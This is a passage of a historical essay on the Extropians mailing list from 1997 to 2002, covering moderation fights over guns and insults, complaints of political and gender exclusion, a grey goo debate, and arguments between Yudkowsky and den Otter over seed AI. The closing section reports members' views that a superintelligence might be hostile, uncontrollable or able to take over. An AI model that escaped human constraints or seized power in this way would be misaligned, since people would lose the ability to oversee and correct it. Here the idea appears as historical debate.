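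Burch argued mainly from ExI's ownership of the list. Because it was private property, he supposed that he and More could "basically do whatever we want" with it. But if they used this power arbitrarily or unfairly, people would leave, and ExI would lose members and influence. He and More therefore tried to hear from the people affected before making a decision. He also argued that anyone who rejects authoritarian rule needs social systems that can respond flexibly to new facts, and that this makes due process especially valuable to libertarians. He suggested it was no coincidence that ExI had involved lawyers from the start.

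This was a better account of how the list worked than the old theory of private courts. Unlike the protection bodies, subscribers could restrain ExI, because they could leave without its permission. But leaving protects people only if enough of them go. ExI could treat one unpopular member very unfairly without losing many others, and might even gain some. People could also leave because the officers were too slow, which was what worried More.

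Burch was also slow to decide what to do about violations, and announced his decision only on the seventh day of the fourteen-day ban. He explained that he had refused to "reflexively" unsubscribe everyone who had used the word "guns". He had first considered the moratorium's purpose and what the people he might punish had known and intended, and then consulted More. As a result, anyone inclined to test the rule had seen several people break it on Monday and still be subscribed on Friday.

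Burch wrote that More had approved his decision, and that he would carry it out that day and post a report with a brief explanation in the evening. The record found so far does not include that report or show whether Burch removed anyone.

### A moderator, or better software

While Burch deliberated, other members discussed permanent solutions. Leitl had suggested to More that ExI create a second, moderated list and had offered to run it. According to Sandberg, writing on 11 June, Leitl joked that he would be a "_very_ fashistoid moderator".

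Leitl's supporters mostly discussed whether he would be fair. A member called Lee, who considered himself one of the more radical libertarians, said that Leitl's politics were often more European but that he didn't fear Leitl would choose posts by their political opinions. E. Shaun Russell agreed, and said he had never read a post by Leitl that lacked a basis in reason. Russell thought even a fairly passive moderator would solve a lot of problems. He blamed the decline on people who had joined within the past year and ranted about "half-baked opinions". Newcomers can't be the whole explanation, since Lorrey was prominent enough by 1997 to have his name in a thread's subject line.

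Sandberg was more interested in what a moderator could add. He had talked to Alexander Bard, who had run a successful Swedish discussion list for several years. Bard kept notes on interesting topics and introduced one whenever the conversation flagged. He held traffic back when it was heavy, or during holidays, so that people would not return to too much mail. He didn't have to punish anyone to do this, but somebody had to pay attention to the list every day, and ExI depended on volunteers.

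On 15 June, More (1999) said in *Improving the Extropians list* that ExI was considering a moderated list and wanted suggestions first. He had already proposed replacing the single list with a group of more focused boards, an idea called NodeNet that had not worked out so far. Two days later he said that he still liked NodeNet, and that he might revive an old list for essays because Hanson had been urging people to post well-developed papers. He also raised the possibility of shutting down the Extropians list while ExI reconsidered what it was for.

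A subscriber posting as Technotranscendence repeated his earlier proposal to limit each person to three posts a day and each message to 5K (about 5,000 characters). These limits would have dealt directly with the cause Burch had named, a few people writing too much, and nobody would have had to decide which posts were about guns. The size limit would also have discouraged replies that quoted five old messages, but it would have made the long, careful arguments that Hanson wanted harder to post. May had also judged the quotas of the early 1990s a failure.

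Timothy Bates wanted the server to require a keyword in every subject line so that people could filter by topic. Dancing Heart Rising, another subscriber, replied that the list had tried keywords before without enforcing them, and that people had stopped using them. META: had been the most common, and Phillips had just shown that a label means little if writers can put it on any message.

On 27 June, the day after the moratorium was due to end, Leitl explained his plan in more detail and then argued against it. Everything the moderator rejected would have gone to an unmoderated list, so anyone subscribed to both would still have received every message. This would have made moderation much less like censorship. But Leitl objected that the plan would force everyone to accept a single measure of quality. He and Cris Rasch had come up with an alternative that day, in which the server would store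 each subscriber's ratings of all the others and use them to filter that person's mail. With about 1,000 subscribers, the server would have to store a million small numbers, which Leitl considered manageable.

The candidate for moderator had returned to filters, more refined than those Cromwell's software had offered in 1993. Newcomers would presumably still see everything, because they had not rated anyone yet.

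Robert Bradbury, meanwhile, planned a discussion server modelled on the technology site Slashdot. On 21 June Sandberg quoted Bradbury's warning that it would not happen overnight. In August, after ExI's Extro 4 conference, Bradbury (1999) listed the next steps in *Extro4/Web/Mailing List Working Group*. He would set up the machine, a colleague would connect a prototype to the mailing list, and another member would soon release new filtering software for the group to compare.

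### What changed after the ban

The archive numbers its messages in sequence, which allows a rough estimate of traffic. From 3 to 10 June, before the ban, members sent more than 100 messages a day. They averaged about 73 a day between the mornings of 11 and 18 June, and about 49 from then until 27 June.

The list became much quieter, but the ban was probably not the only reason. Traffic fell again after 18 June, when most people had already stopped writing about guns. The debate over the ban had also generated mail, which would have died down once Burch announced a decision. The numbering doesn't separate gun messages from the rest, so it can't show what share of the month's traffic they made up.

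The two main opponents, Lorrey and Dees, were back on the list by October 2000, arguing about gun statistics again in a thread called "GUNS: Why here?", and Chuck Kuecker said he didn't want to get "the whole shouting match started again". They were still arguing in August 2001, when Lorrey answered a post in which Dees accused him of "typical spleen-venting".

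## Personal attacks and political exclusion, 2000–2002

Between 2000 and 2002, members of the Extropians list made two complaints about it, which they often treated as one. Many disliked the insults. Some also said that people were leaving because of opinions that members stated quite politely, such as opinions about the poor or about women. ExI could enforce a rule against insults, but that would not help readers who found the opinions themselves repellent.

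### Insults during the Afghanistan war

The worst insults of late 2001 came during an argument over the war in Afghanistan. On 21 November Yudkowsky wrote that some members wanted every argument for the war to be right and every argument against it to be wrong, and took any departure from this "as a personal insult or even a personal threat". He compared the war with his own cause, the Singularity, which meant the changes expected to follow the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that he had heard some very bad arguments for the Singularity, and that people who found the flaws in them were helping everyone, not threatening the survival of the species.

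Yudkowsky also complained, in capital letters, that he was tired of seeing Extropians call each other names. Newstrom replied that the name-calling had been one of the most depressing things in his life for the previous few years, because he had imagined that a group of highly intelligent people could accomplish great things.

Late that night Jeff Davis, who had helped identify violators of the 1999 gun ban, quoted them both and asked why nobody had tried to fix the problem. John Clark had been abusing another member, Samantha Atkins, in what Davis called "puke, spewage, idiot, etc" language. Davis thought the members who had commented on this, including Newstrom and Yudkowsky, had been too careful. But he mostly blamed the list's owners, who rarely enforced their rules. He wanted "a policy with teeth: behave or be gone".

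The list's administrator, E. Shaun Russell, answered two hours later. In 1999 he had thought that even a fairly passive moderator would solve many of the list's problems, but now that he had the job he preferred to leave people alone. Russell (2001), in *List Rules Part 1*, wrote that he was unhappy about the attacks but had seen nothing bad enough to deal with "in an authoritarian manner", and that "a spontaneous order of sorts" had always worked things out in the long run. He said that the general consensus favoured a hands-off approach except in extreme cases such as the gun moratorium, and that nobody had complained to him directly. He would forward any post that worried him to More, who would decide with Burch and the board whether to act.

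Atkins sent a complaint within two and a half hours. She wrote that Clark's and Michael Lorrey's treatment of her obviously broke the rule against personal attacks, and that "either the rule means something or it doesn't". She could mostly ignore the insults, but they made her less willing to take part, and she had lately been tempted several times to give up on the list. She found it harder to accept being told that the posts broke no rule. She did not identify a particular message or certify that she had tried to settle the matter privately, so if ExI still used its 1998 procedure, it could have rejected her complaint on formal grounds.

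In his second post that afternoon, Davis doubted that the consensus Russell described existed and made his own formal request for a poll of the members to find out. He also took back some of the blame, which he said belonged to himself and everyone else who had seen the problem and not acted sooner. He wrote that the remedy didn't have to be harsh, since ExI could intercept an offensive post and return it to the writer with a suggestion to redraft it.

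This would have been gentler than suspension and would have spared the target as well as the bystanders. But the volunteers who ran the list would have had to read every message before it went out.

Davis came close to identifying a weakness in Russell's appeal to spontaneous order. Quarrels may well die down because people who dislike the insults leave and fewer remain to object.

### "Zero tolerance"

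Less than three weeks later, ExI took a firmer line in the December issue of *Exponent*, its newsletter for members, announcing "a zero tolerance policy" on ad hominem attacks.

Lee Daniel Crocker called this a "zero-intelligence policy". He argued that a fixed rule replaces human judgment with something worse, and that by accepting one, members weakened their case against such rules elsewhere. He thought judgments of bad behaviour are subjective and should be, and that ExI should say it would act whenever its officers found someone's conduct inappropriate, and stand behind what it did. He said he would be far more likely to support a decision if a person took responsibility for it.

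Russell replied that if the administrators could choose which offenders to ban, their likes and dislikes would bias the choice, so the rule had to cover everyone from Anders Sandberg to "the newest newbie". His own conduct in November supports his argument better than anything in his reply. He had used his judgment then, and as a result two established posters went on as before while the woman they had insulted thought about leaving. Still, no rule can remove judgment entirely, because someone has to decide whether a given sentence is an attack.

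Russell also challenged anyone to show that a personal attack could be productive. Robert Bradbury replied that an attack could help its target by making him question an evil or plainly false position, as long as the attacker also gave reasons. His example was his own proposal for responding to the September 11 attacks, for which he thought someone would have been justified in calling him a "blithering idiot". He conceded that few people choose such words carefully enough, and that the tactic may work only with a friend or face to face. He gave members limited permission to insult him on these terms, preferably off the list.

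Russell answered that a critic could call an idea ludicrous and explain why, without calling its author stupid. Someone might change his mind when his idea is challenged, but he can hardly respond to being called an idiot with "Yes, you're right. I am an idiot." This was a good answer to Bradbury, whose attack would have needed reasons anyway. It also shows that the policy restricted little, since members could still be as scornful as they liked about each other's beliefs.

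More intervened early on 11 December, in a post headed "Let's be clear about the ad hominem rule". He pointed out that the list's rules did not mention zero tolerance. They prohibited personal attacks and libel, and allowed offenders to be removed "without notice". Members who were attacked were supposed to complain to Russell and take the matter off the list rather than retaliate. Davis had quoted the same prohibition in November, so only the promise in the newsletter to enforce it was new.

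More then described a policy milder than either the newsletter or the written rule. Malicious attacks would bring a warning and then suspension. If a topic angered many people at once, ExI might suspend the topic instead, as it had with guns. Friends could insult each other playfully. The rule protected only list members, so anyone could still call Osama bin Laden "a hairy stupid goat". ExI would presume that an apparent violation was wrong, but the writer could try to show that it had not been offensive.

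More's version gave Crocker the human judgment he wanted, and it partly addressed Russell's worry about bias, since the presumption against the writer would be the same for everyone. Clark would have had to explain why "idiot" was harmless, without Atkins having to prove that it had hurt her. Crocker withdrew what he called his rant. In *EXPONENT*, Natasha Vita-More (2001) thanked him and asked whether anyone had something productive to say about the rest of the newsletter.

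Members also disagreed about whether words can hurt people at all. Atkins had compared verbal abuse to pulling a gun or beating up an opponent during a debate. She wrote that nobody would want discretion about those acts, and that there was nothing subjective about when people had started calling each other names. Crocker answered that words are not violence and that anyone harmed by them had only himself to blame. He had argued similarly in 1997 that tolerance is the listener's job.

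Yudkowsky took a position between them. He declared that no words could harm him, and that if they did it would be his own problem. But he thought people had to make this declaration for themselves, because withstanding words takes psychological strength that some people have had no chance to build. Still, he thought it fair to expect anyone posting to the list to be at least as strong as a normal adult, which was enough to withstand the words people had been using there.

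Atkins replied that all this was irrelevant, because the question was whether personal attacks were a valid part of rational discussion. She was right about that. Even if insults had bothered none of the subscribers, calling someone an idiot would still have added nothing to the discussion of Afghanistan, and several hundred people would still have had to read it.

On 12 December Yudkowsky agreed with Clark that the rule should say "name calling" instead of "ad hominem", since ExI was trying to stop rudeness. He explained that an ad hominem argument is a logical mistake, which a person can make politely by dismissing a speaker's evidence because of the speaker's motives. It is rude to call a speaker an idiot and then refute him point by point, but the argument may still be correct.

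Atkins said she couldn't believe that rational adults were still debating whether to be civil. Yudkowsky answered on 13 December that even if the reasons for civility were much stronger, it might have disadvantages, and enforcing it might have others. He didn't see how the list could ever agree on this. "Only the decision of the list owners enables any resolution at all", he wrote. If he was right, the poll that Davis wanted would have shown what most members preferred without ending the dispute. Russell had taken a very different position three weeks earlier, saying that members would sort things out if the owners left them alone.

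None of these posts mentions a penalty for Clark or Lorrey. Lorrey was back in political quarrels by early January, when Yudkowsky described the list as "aggressively open, uncensored, unmoderated". He presumably meant that nobody screened the messages, but he would have been less likely to choose those words if ExI had been visibly enforcing its rule.

### The supporter who objected to calm posts

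Davis had cited Paul Hughes as an example of how the insults were hurting ExI. Hughes had quit the list after reporting that his friends considered Extropians "a bunch of fascists". Davis blamed members who would not treat each other with respect: "Not fascists, just jerks." But Paul Hughes's own explanation had been almost the opposite.

On 6 September 2000, in a thread about why he was boycotting Extropy, Paul Hughes wrote that nearly everyone he had told about the movement looked it up and came back with a remark about fascists. He used to defend it by asking how anyone could object to people who wanted to live longer and reach for the stars. They told him they objected to the members' strong stance on free markets and almost religious reverence for the ideas of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest.

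Paul Hughes favoured free markets and had come to support competing private currencies. But he said that neither he nor anyone else had shown how a market would protect the civil rights of people who couldn't pay for protection. This is a serious question about privately produced law, and it was the kind of question about means that Hal Finney had welcomed in his old introduction.

More thought Paul Hughes's reaction was out of proportion. He said that several people had discussed the issue with Hughes calmly and reasonably, that quarrels on the list were milder and rarer than on many others, and that ExI had recently reissued its rules to further enforce civility. Hughes answered that his complaint was "*not* about civility". He found rudeness tiresome, but he couldn't stand "the calm and rational posts" in favour of a system where only the wealthy could afford basic protection. He no longer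 wanted to be associated with anyone who advocated it.

More's defence of the list's manners therefore did not address the complaint, and stricter enforcement would not have either. His better response was to ask why someone who disliked the politics should also reject ExI's conferences, local meetings and principles, which did not require any particular economic system. Paul Hughes said he didn't reject those, and admitted that calling for a boycott might have been an overreaction. He wanted to express public disgust at what he saw as widespread disdain for the poor.

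His evidence has limits. He said several members believed the poor "by definition do not deserve anything", but he didn't name them, and the phrase may have been his own summary of their views. When More asked who regarded ExI as a joke, he refused to identify people without their permission, but he said they included the founder of a defunct cyberculture magazine and a close friend who had a doctorate in computer science and did AI research. If that description is accurate, politics had put off someone who could have checked the list's claims about AI.

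Dave Forsey, a former professor of computer graphics who had no part in the quarrel, gave a similar impression the following year. He had been reading silently for a few months when he answered Davis's call for a poll. He thought "fascist" was stretching it, but the members seemed to him to be "techno-religious ideologues" with a parochial outlook. He didn't mention insults. He stayed only because he received the messages in bundles, which let him throw away 90 per cent of them.

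### James Hughes and his critics

James Hughes, who advocated a more democratic transhumanism, wrote in the March 2002 version of his paper that the list "often was filled with vituperative attacks on divergent points of view" and had alienated a sizeable group of people who still sympathised with transhumanism. He added that some women had left because the dominant style of argument was adolescent and "hyper-masculine". Hughes hoped for a broader movement and saw the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) as a start. Nick Bostrom had organised the WTA in 1997 to accommodate more political views than the Extropians did.

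In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a post of 6 January 2002, Hughes had invited members to comment on an earlier version. Its abstract traced the movement to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and a militant form of libertarianism. Vita-More called this incorrect and listed some of the people behind the movement: the futurist FM-2030, who was of Iranian background and born in Belgium; More, who was British and not affluent; and herself, a woman who had lived in Italy and Japan and had been a Green and a Democrat. Her examples were a fair answer to a claim about the movement's origins. They did not address who was comfortable on the mailing list in 2002, or women leaving it, but the version she was answering may not have raised those issues.

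More objected to the tone and apparent purpose of the whole essay. As an example, he cited a quotation from Max M. Rasmussen, who had praised a European conference for more refined discussion than was often seen on the Extropians list. More said it was ludicrous to compare any email list with a meeting in person, because people are naturally more refined face to face.

That rebuts Rasmussen's comparison but does not address Hughes's own experience. Hughes replied that he had expressed democratic socialist views on the list at various times over eight years and had been "routinely flamed". He acknowledged that he had seen more left-of-centre opinion there in the last year. As a recent example of flaming, he quoted Lorrey's response to the essay, in which Lorrey equated social democracy with Bolshevism and joked about re-education camps.

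Yudkowsky thought Hughes was generalising from the posts that offended him. He argued that people on an open forum expressed a wider range of opinion than Hughes was used to, and that Hughes noticed one end of the range because he found it morally offensive. He also argued that quoting one person proved nothing about the other members, and added that the list had also had some vocal and "profoundly unenlightened" liberals and socialists.

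He was right that one post couldn't show what most members believed. But in the same message he named Lorrey as one of three people whose "enormously voluminous posts" he had been trying to counteract with a thread about all of humanity being in the same boat. Newcomers mostly read whoever writes the most, so three prolific people can drive them away even if everybody else disagrees with those three.

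Other replies treated the political question as open. Steve Nichols, who promoted a separate "post-human" movement, disputed the word "American" but agreed that groups in the United States leaned towards right-wing libertarianism and European ones towards green politics. Sandberg called the essay important but rejected its conclusions. He thought that liberal democrats and libertarians shared a respect for the individual, and differed mainly in how they ranked certain rights and how much coercion they would accept. He also agreed with part of the complaint about quality, recalling that as the lists got noisier, any discussion that moved from engineering to politics filled up with people who had strong opinions and little knowledge.

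One poster, replying on 9 January, conceded that the old principle of Spontaneous Order had put off many people otherwise interested in transhumanism, but argued that non-libertarian transhumanism made little sense. The WTA claimed to be politically neutral, yet it stated in its declaration that people had a moral right to enhance themselves. The poster reasoned that it would therefore be immoral for society to stop them, which was the libertarian position.

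The argument works only if social democrats must deny that right. Someone can believe both that adults should be free to alter their own bodies and that taxes should pay for poor people's medicine, as Hughes roughly did. The argument combined the two questions, much as the 1996 welcome message had by treating opposition to socialized medicine as one of the basics.

On 15 January Forrest Bishop replied to Hughes with a parody. After thanking him for his "deeply resonant and progressive discourse", Bishop wrote several paragraphs of left-wing jargon about solidarity, global government and the "holistic mixmaster" of the categorical imperative. He didn't call Hughes names, so the post would have been hard to punish under the rule on personal attacks. He also didn't address anything Hughes had said about poverty, rights or the role of government.

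Hughes did not always answer arguments either. He had explained the Singularity's appeal as a "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. Yudkowsky objected that believers gave specific technical reasons, and that a critic had to show those reasons were inadequate before attributing the belief to religious longing. By the distinction Yudkowsky had drawn in December, Hughes's explanation was an ad hominem argument without name calling.

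### Who answered the poll

The poll in Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) ran in February and March 2002, after most of these replies. More than 80 per cent of respondents were male and 8 per cent gave their gender as something other than male or female, so fewer than 12 per cent were women. Politically, 56 per cent were libertarian or anarchist, 18 per cent liberal to left in the American sense, 5 per cent conservative or moderate, 15 per cent "other" and 7 per cent apolitical.

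Thirty per cent of respondents earned less than $10,000 a year, many of them presumably students, while 24 per cent earned $100,000 or more. Most respondents had done some postgraduate study.

The respondents chose themselves, so these figures may not represent all subscribers or readers. People who cared about the community were probably more likely to answer, and people who had left in disgust were unlikely to. The poll therefore can't show whether the list drove away women or socialists. A list founded by libertarian men who worked with computers might have had a similar makeup even if everyone had been polite. The poll does support Hughes's claim that libertarians were the largest group, and it gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim of a wide range, since almost one respondent in five was on the left.

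### Women who left, and one who threatened to

Better evidence about women comes from Kathryn Aegis, who answered yet another thread asking where the women were in February 1998, four years before the essay. Over two years she had received many notes from women who had read the Extropians list or a separate Transhumanist list for a while and then left. Most said they had seen strong expressions of misogyny. Some had received very rude sexual advances from men on the list, and others had been treated as though they had no brains. When Aegis became the first woman to post on the Transhumanist list, at least fifteen men told her they didn't want girls there, and two asked the list's owner to remove her. The owner and several other men, including an Anders who was probably Sandberg, took her side in a fight that lasted about two weeks.

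Aegis didn't say how many notes came from each list, and the fifteen men belonged to the other list. Her account still supports Hughes, because she wrote it long before he wrote his essay. It also describes behaviour that a rule about public posts might not cover. If the advances came by private email, an administrator would have known about them only if the women had complained, and they had left instead.

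In May 2002, women objected to a discussion that some members considered calm. In a long thread, members had debated whether the law should prevent parents from killing their young children. According to Atkins, someone had also used a lifeboat example to argue that women were, with a few exceptions, worth less than men. Gina Miller wrote that she couldn't believe what she was reading about harm to children and women. Lee Corbin, who had been defending unpopular views in the thread, sent her a long, friendly open letter. Finney (2002) found it "very strange" that Corbin had avoided the part of Miller's message about his own posts. Amara Graps said that the way people on the list treated life made her feel like throwing up.

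Bradbury defended discussing the subject by comparing it to triage, which medical students discuss even though it means deciding whom to leave untreated. He admitted that he had not read most of the thread.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, disagreed with Corbin's ideas but sympathised with his situation. Dai wrote that Corbin had concluded that a very popular view was wrong, and had met revulsion and calls for censorship when he explained why. Dai challenged everyone to stop using phrases such as "it churns my stomach" and to write "I strongly disagree with you because ..." instead.

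Atkins replied that nobody had called for censorship, which is different from strong repugnance. She argued that a purely intellectual answer implies that both sides hold respectable opinions, and women could hardly grant this when one opinion was that their whole sex had less value. She thought the men would have severely flamed a woman who said the same about them. Asking women to leave out their feelings, she argued, meant welcoming them only if they argued in a stereotypically masculine way, and she urged readers to "correct it if you value our continuing participation".

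Dai's rule helps anyone with an unwelcome idea. A member who believed that AI would probably kill everyone also needed readers to consider the reasons before reacting to the conclusion. But the rule is much harder on some people than on others. Atkins had to argue calmly for the value of her own life, while Corbin could treat the question as a puzzle. Atkins could tolerate disagreement, since she had kept posting her opinions about September 11 although many members objected to them.

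After talking to Corbin privately, Finney publicly apologised to him for having called his letter insincere and manipulative. Finney wrote that in Corbin's place he would have told Miller that he was sorry to have distressed her but had sincere reasons for his beliefs. Such a reply might have made Miller feel better treated, but the opinions that upset her would have stayed on the list.

Some people left for reasons other than insults or politics. That spring, James Rogers wrote in *Past Extropians* that most of the old contributors were too busy, found little value in the current messages, or both. He thought new members saw very little distinctively Extropian discussion, so the list offered them little they couldn't find elsewhere. In June Rogers left too, saying that communities evolve and that he had somehow ended up "on the margins" of this one. He planned to keep supporting ExI. He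 thanked the list for arguments that had changed his mind in a few cases, and credited Crocker with reversing his view of the death penalty.

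## Which warnings about nanotechnology and AI got a hearing, 1997–2002

In the essay he announced on 6 January 2002, James Hughes wrote that the Extropians list only occasionally discussed the catastrophic consequences of new technologies. He said members "generally waved off" these dangers as easy to remedy, or as acceptable given the enormous rewards. He found this more understandable in people who believed in the Singularity, which he compared to the Second Coming.

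Yudkowsky replied within two hours that the positions people had taken on the list directly contradicted the idea that believing in the Singularity made them dismiss dangers. His example was the 1997 "goo prophylaxis" debate about protecting the world from grey goo, an imagined disaster in which self-copying nanomachines consume all life. He thought he could claim "the most worried outlook" of anyone who took part.

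This answered Hughes's explanation better than it answered his main charge. If one of the keenest believers in the Singularity was also the most worried person in the debate, the belief hadn't made him complacent. But by his own account everyone else was less worried, and Hughes was describing them too. In the March version of the essay, Hughes conceded that believers in the Singularity relied on rational arguments about measurable trends, but he didn't change the sentence about dismissing risks.

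### The goo prophylaxis debate

The debate began on 18 August 1997, when Bostrom (1997), in *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, asked how best to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He thought an early form of nanotechnology might be able to kill all intelligent life on Earth before people had settled much of space. He suggested a world government as one possible answer and asked whether anybody had a better idea. He had heard people defend everyone's right to own a nuclear weapon. He found this absurd because one bomb could kill more than a million people and probably more than one person in a million would use theirs, so everybody would die.

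Dan Clemmensen replied that governments might control nuclear weapons because making them takes a large industrial base that is hard to hide. To stop people from making weapons with nanotechnology, he argued, a government would have to watch the entire population more closely than any state ever had, and he wasn't sure even that would help. Sandberg agreed. He expected the controls to grow into a police state that still couldn't be certain of stopping "nerds in basements". He would rather invest in several "active shields" (defensive nanomachines) and make his slightly different from everybody else's.

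A member who signed as Wax objected more on principle. He argued that if governments banned the technology, only people who wanted to commit mass destruction would have it. If everyone had it and one person in a million was a maniac, a million others could make sure their defences were good enough. Members later made much the same argument about handguns. The argument works only if defending against the weapon is about as easy as attacking with it, which Bostrom doubted. On 20 August he asked if anybody had studied whether active shields would work. K. Eric Drexler had told him that a stable world with both nanotechnology and intelligent life was possible. Bostrom tended to agree, but feared there might be no survivable way to get there.

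By 26 August the thread was called "Goo prophylaxis". Finney predicted shifting war zones between fairly stable regions. Bostrom's intuition was instead that the first group with nanotechnology might well take over the world. Mark Grant mocked this with invented posts from the Extropians lists of 1937 and 1337, which made the same prediction about nuclear weapons and gunpowder. Yudkowsky answered that gunpowder couldn't subdue an enemy within days, and that nuclear weapons could have but nobody had used them that way. He added that nanotechnology copies itself, so everyone could have it. He thought the world might be about as stable as it already was with three or four owners. With more than a hundred, he wrote, "We'd be doomed," because it would be as if each had a nuclear arsenal.

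Earlier the same day, Bostrom had narrowed the question to goo that someone built to destroy, because he thought engineers could prevent accidental goo by designing machines that didn't mutate. A religious fanatic might spray it over a forest at night from a small aeroplane, and one such person would be enough. He wrote that the basic issue was whether a private immune system could cope with such an attack.

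Sandberg proposed a defence against grey goo that would divide a city into compartments with diamond walls, detect any goo that got in, and turn the infected compartment into a "scar" of inert material. Simple "antibodies" would stick to the goo and jam it. Yudkowsky's main objection was "destruction by induction", named after mathematical induction. If an attacker can destroy one cell of the defence, he can destroy the next one the same way, until none are left. The defender must therefore grow the defence faster than the attacker destroys it, or build cells that nobody can destroy. Sandberg suggested that the defender could also sacrifice a few cells if this removed the threat. Yudkowsky replied that if the scar material was so tough, Sandberg should have built the outer wall from it.

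Sandberg admitted that he had been too defensive and that slowing the goo wouldn't defeat it. Yudkowsky was pleased by Sandberg's point that it is easier to make goo inert than to build something that eats it, because this would be a real advantage for the defence. But he still thought it entirely possible that the goo would win on every planet where somebody released it. He proposed moving everyone into separate space colonies before releasing nanotechnology on Earth.

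Bostrom found it remarkable how many people were sure an effective defence must be possible. He called this "blind faith", which the Extropian Principles told members to shun. He wrote that these people were making another leap of faith in assuming that the world could get through the arrival of nanotechnology without regulation, and he suspected "some ideological prejudice at the bottom of this".

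Other members thought the danger was remote. In a message that Bostrom quoted, Carl Feynman argued that the smallest self-copying machine would need about a million bits of design information, roughly as much as a car. In *Goo prophylaxis*, Forste (1997) agreed that the work would take a long time and many engineers. He expected openly published research to keep up with any secret project unless governments spent large amounts of tax money on secrecy, and he considered that one more reason to shrink the public sector. He thought parts of the thread were starting to look like "disasturbation". He worried more about engineered plagues, and expected accidents with biological weapons, perhaps killing millions, long before nanotechnology became a serious threat.

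Forste sneered in his message, but he also offered a competing forecast. It would be unfair to call the message a dismissal, because he thought the others were worrying about the wrong catastrophe.

On 2 September Finney reviewed two proposed remedies, Yudkowsky's evacuation and Bostrom's suggestion of uploading everyone, whether they agreed or not, into a virtual world whose physical laws would prevent them from hurting each other. Finney doubted that the first laboratories with nanotechnology would attempt either, since both required huge engineering projects and unusual arrogance. He expected the laboratories to start work on defences almost immediately, which would probably mean making destructive goo in the lab. He also thought the public deserved a say, and suspected that most people would choose a more moderate and controlled future than Extropians wanted, with less access to technology.

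The next day, in *Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) listed four points on which he thought members might be close to a consensus: that continued research would eventually produce nanotechnology; that an immune system would have to be global; that without one, all life would soon die out if everybody could make nanomachines; and that a power with no ethical motives would gain more than it lost by eliminating its competitors, if it could.

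The replies showed little consensus. Forste called Bostrom's last point "flat-out false" because it ignored comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a much more productive party gains by trading. Finney answered that the winner would gain control of its rivals' resources instead of losing access to them, but he conceded that the takeover might permanently destroy useful information. Forrest Bishop, who set several members' answers side by side, considered that information irreplaceable and strongly disagreed with Bostrom's point. He also quoted a warning from Feynman, who had been posting less than usual, that "my silence does not indicate that I have come to agree". Sandberg liked the idea of a consensus list but thought Bostrom had slanted this one toward his own views. Another poster wrote that the global immune system would consist of everyone making their own machines,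 and opposed the alternative of a central one.

Bostrom revised the list the next day to allow for several immune systems, side by side or overlapping, as long as they left no large area unprotected. He joked that he was looking for a consensus of the wise, whom he defined as people who mostly agreed with him. Damien Sullivan complained that words such as "sizable" and "certain minimum technology level" were too vague to test. Bostrom tried again, and eventually claimed that in the long run an island can't defend itself against a sea. On 5 September, Sullivan was baffled that a sea of mindless goo was supposed to improve its technology when the intelligent people would all be in the cities. He added that a nanotechnology lab that wiped out everyone else wouldn't know how to cure its own staff's diseases or build a spaceship.

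At least a dozen people had argued about the danger over eighteen days, and some of them changed their positions. Hughes's phrase "easily remediable" describes Wax's view fairly well, but not that of Sandberg, who had called his shields "perhaps the best we can get". Bostrom had started with world government as the remedy, but none of his four points mentioned it, and the debate had turned to whether private defences would work.

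### Den Otter and Yudkowsky on AI

Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology made him more eager to build AI. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that could improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people, and he hoped to finish before anyone used nanomachines in a war. Other members warned him that the AI might be worse than such a war.

The argument was under way by December 1998. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted, Bostrom wrote that he wasn't at all certain a superintelligent being would be moral, since some very intelligent people are very wicked. Yudkowsky thought that if something was objectively right, the same reasoning would bind a superintelligence. Bostrom (1998) wanted people to build in a moral system, which a superintelligence would understand how to apply as they intended. Yudkowsky considered this exactly the wrong answer, because he wanted the AI to look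 for correct answers instead of ones its programmers had chosen. Billy Brown (1998) agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on such a complex system. He therefore asked why anyone should build one, since doing so was "extremely" dangerous.

D. den Otter was more persistent. In March 1999 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30 per cent or less. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI but expected nanowar before 2015, so he wasn't going to be picky about what kind of Singularity he got. Den Otter answered that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which he called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated superintelligent beings, which the list called Powers. He argued that people could escape goo by going into space but would be completely at the mercy of a Power. He concluded that any Power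 other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

Yudkowsky replied the same morning that if everyone reasoned like this, they would all sabotage one another. He argued that if AI Powers turned out hostile, human ones almost certainly would too. Only the first person to become a Power would then win, and den Otter's chance of being that person was tiny. Michael Lorrey suggested screening the first candidates with lie detectors and making them take an oath of office. Den Otter didn't think this would catch the dangerous candidates, and proposed that a group pool their money and all upload themselves at the same time. Yudkowsky accused him of wanting to climb into the Singularity on "a heap of backstabbed bodies", and said he would trust the AI he was designing over any human,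 including himself.

Yudkowsky and den Otter returned to the dispute in July, in a thread that had begun as a discussion of longevity. By then Yudkowsky thought the evidence on whether superintelligences would be benevolent was so mixed that he might as well flip a coin. He argued that den Otter should still prefer AI. A very pessimistic estimate gave AI a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent, he said, which was ten times better than an optimistic estimate of den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload. Den Otter replied that he wouldn't get into a machine that killed him nine times out of ten, and that the first group could have 6,000 members rather than six. He guessed that uploading them together would give everyone a better than 10 per cent chance of survival, and the participants up to 50 per cent.

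Yudkowsky's comparison had a flaw that neither man dwelt on. It compared everyone's 10 per cent chance of surviving if somebody built an AI with one man's 1 per cent chance of getting into a small group. As Yudkowsky himself had pointed out, people outside that group might also survive if the first uploads were kind. He had a better argument in reply to Den Otter's remark, made with a winking smiley, that stopping him from writing an AI wouldn't be hard. Yudkowsky agreed that a bullet would stop him, but argued that it would delay AI by only a few years and that the extra time would make a nuclear or nanotechnological war more likely. Den Otter compared Yudkowsky's plan to punching holes in a sinking ship. Yudkowsky liked the image, and proposed punching the holes and hoping "we can breathe water".

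This was the closest either man came to the position Hughes described, that the rewards made the risk acceptable. But Yudkowsky overrode the warning about AI and accepted a very high risk because he thought the threat of goo made waiting even more dangerous.

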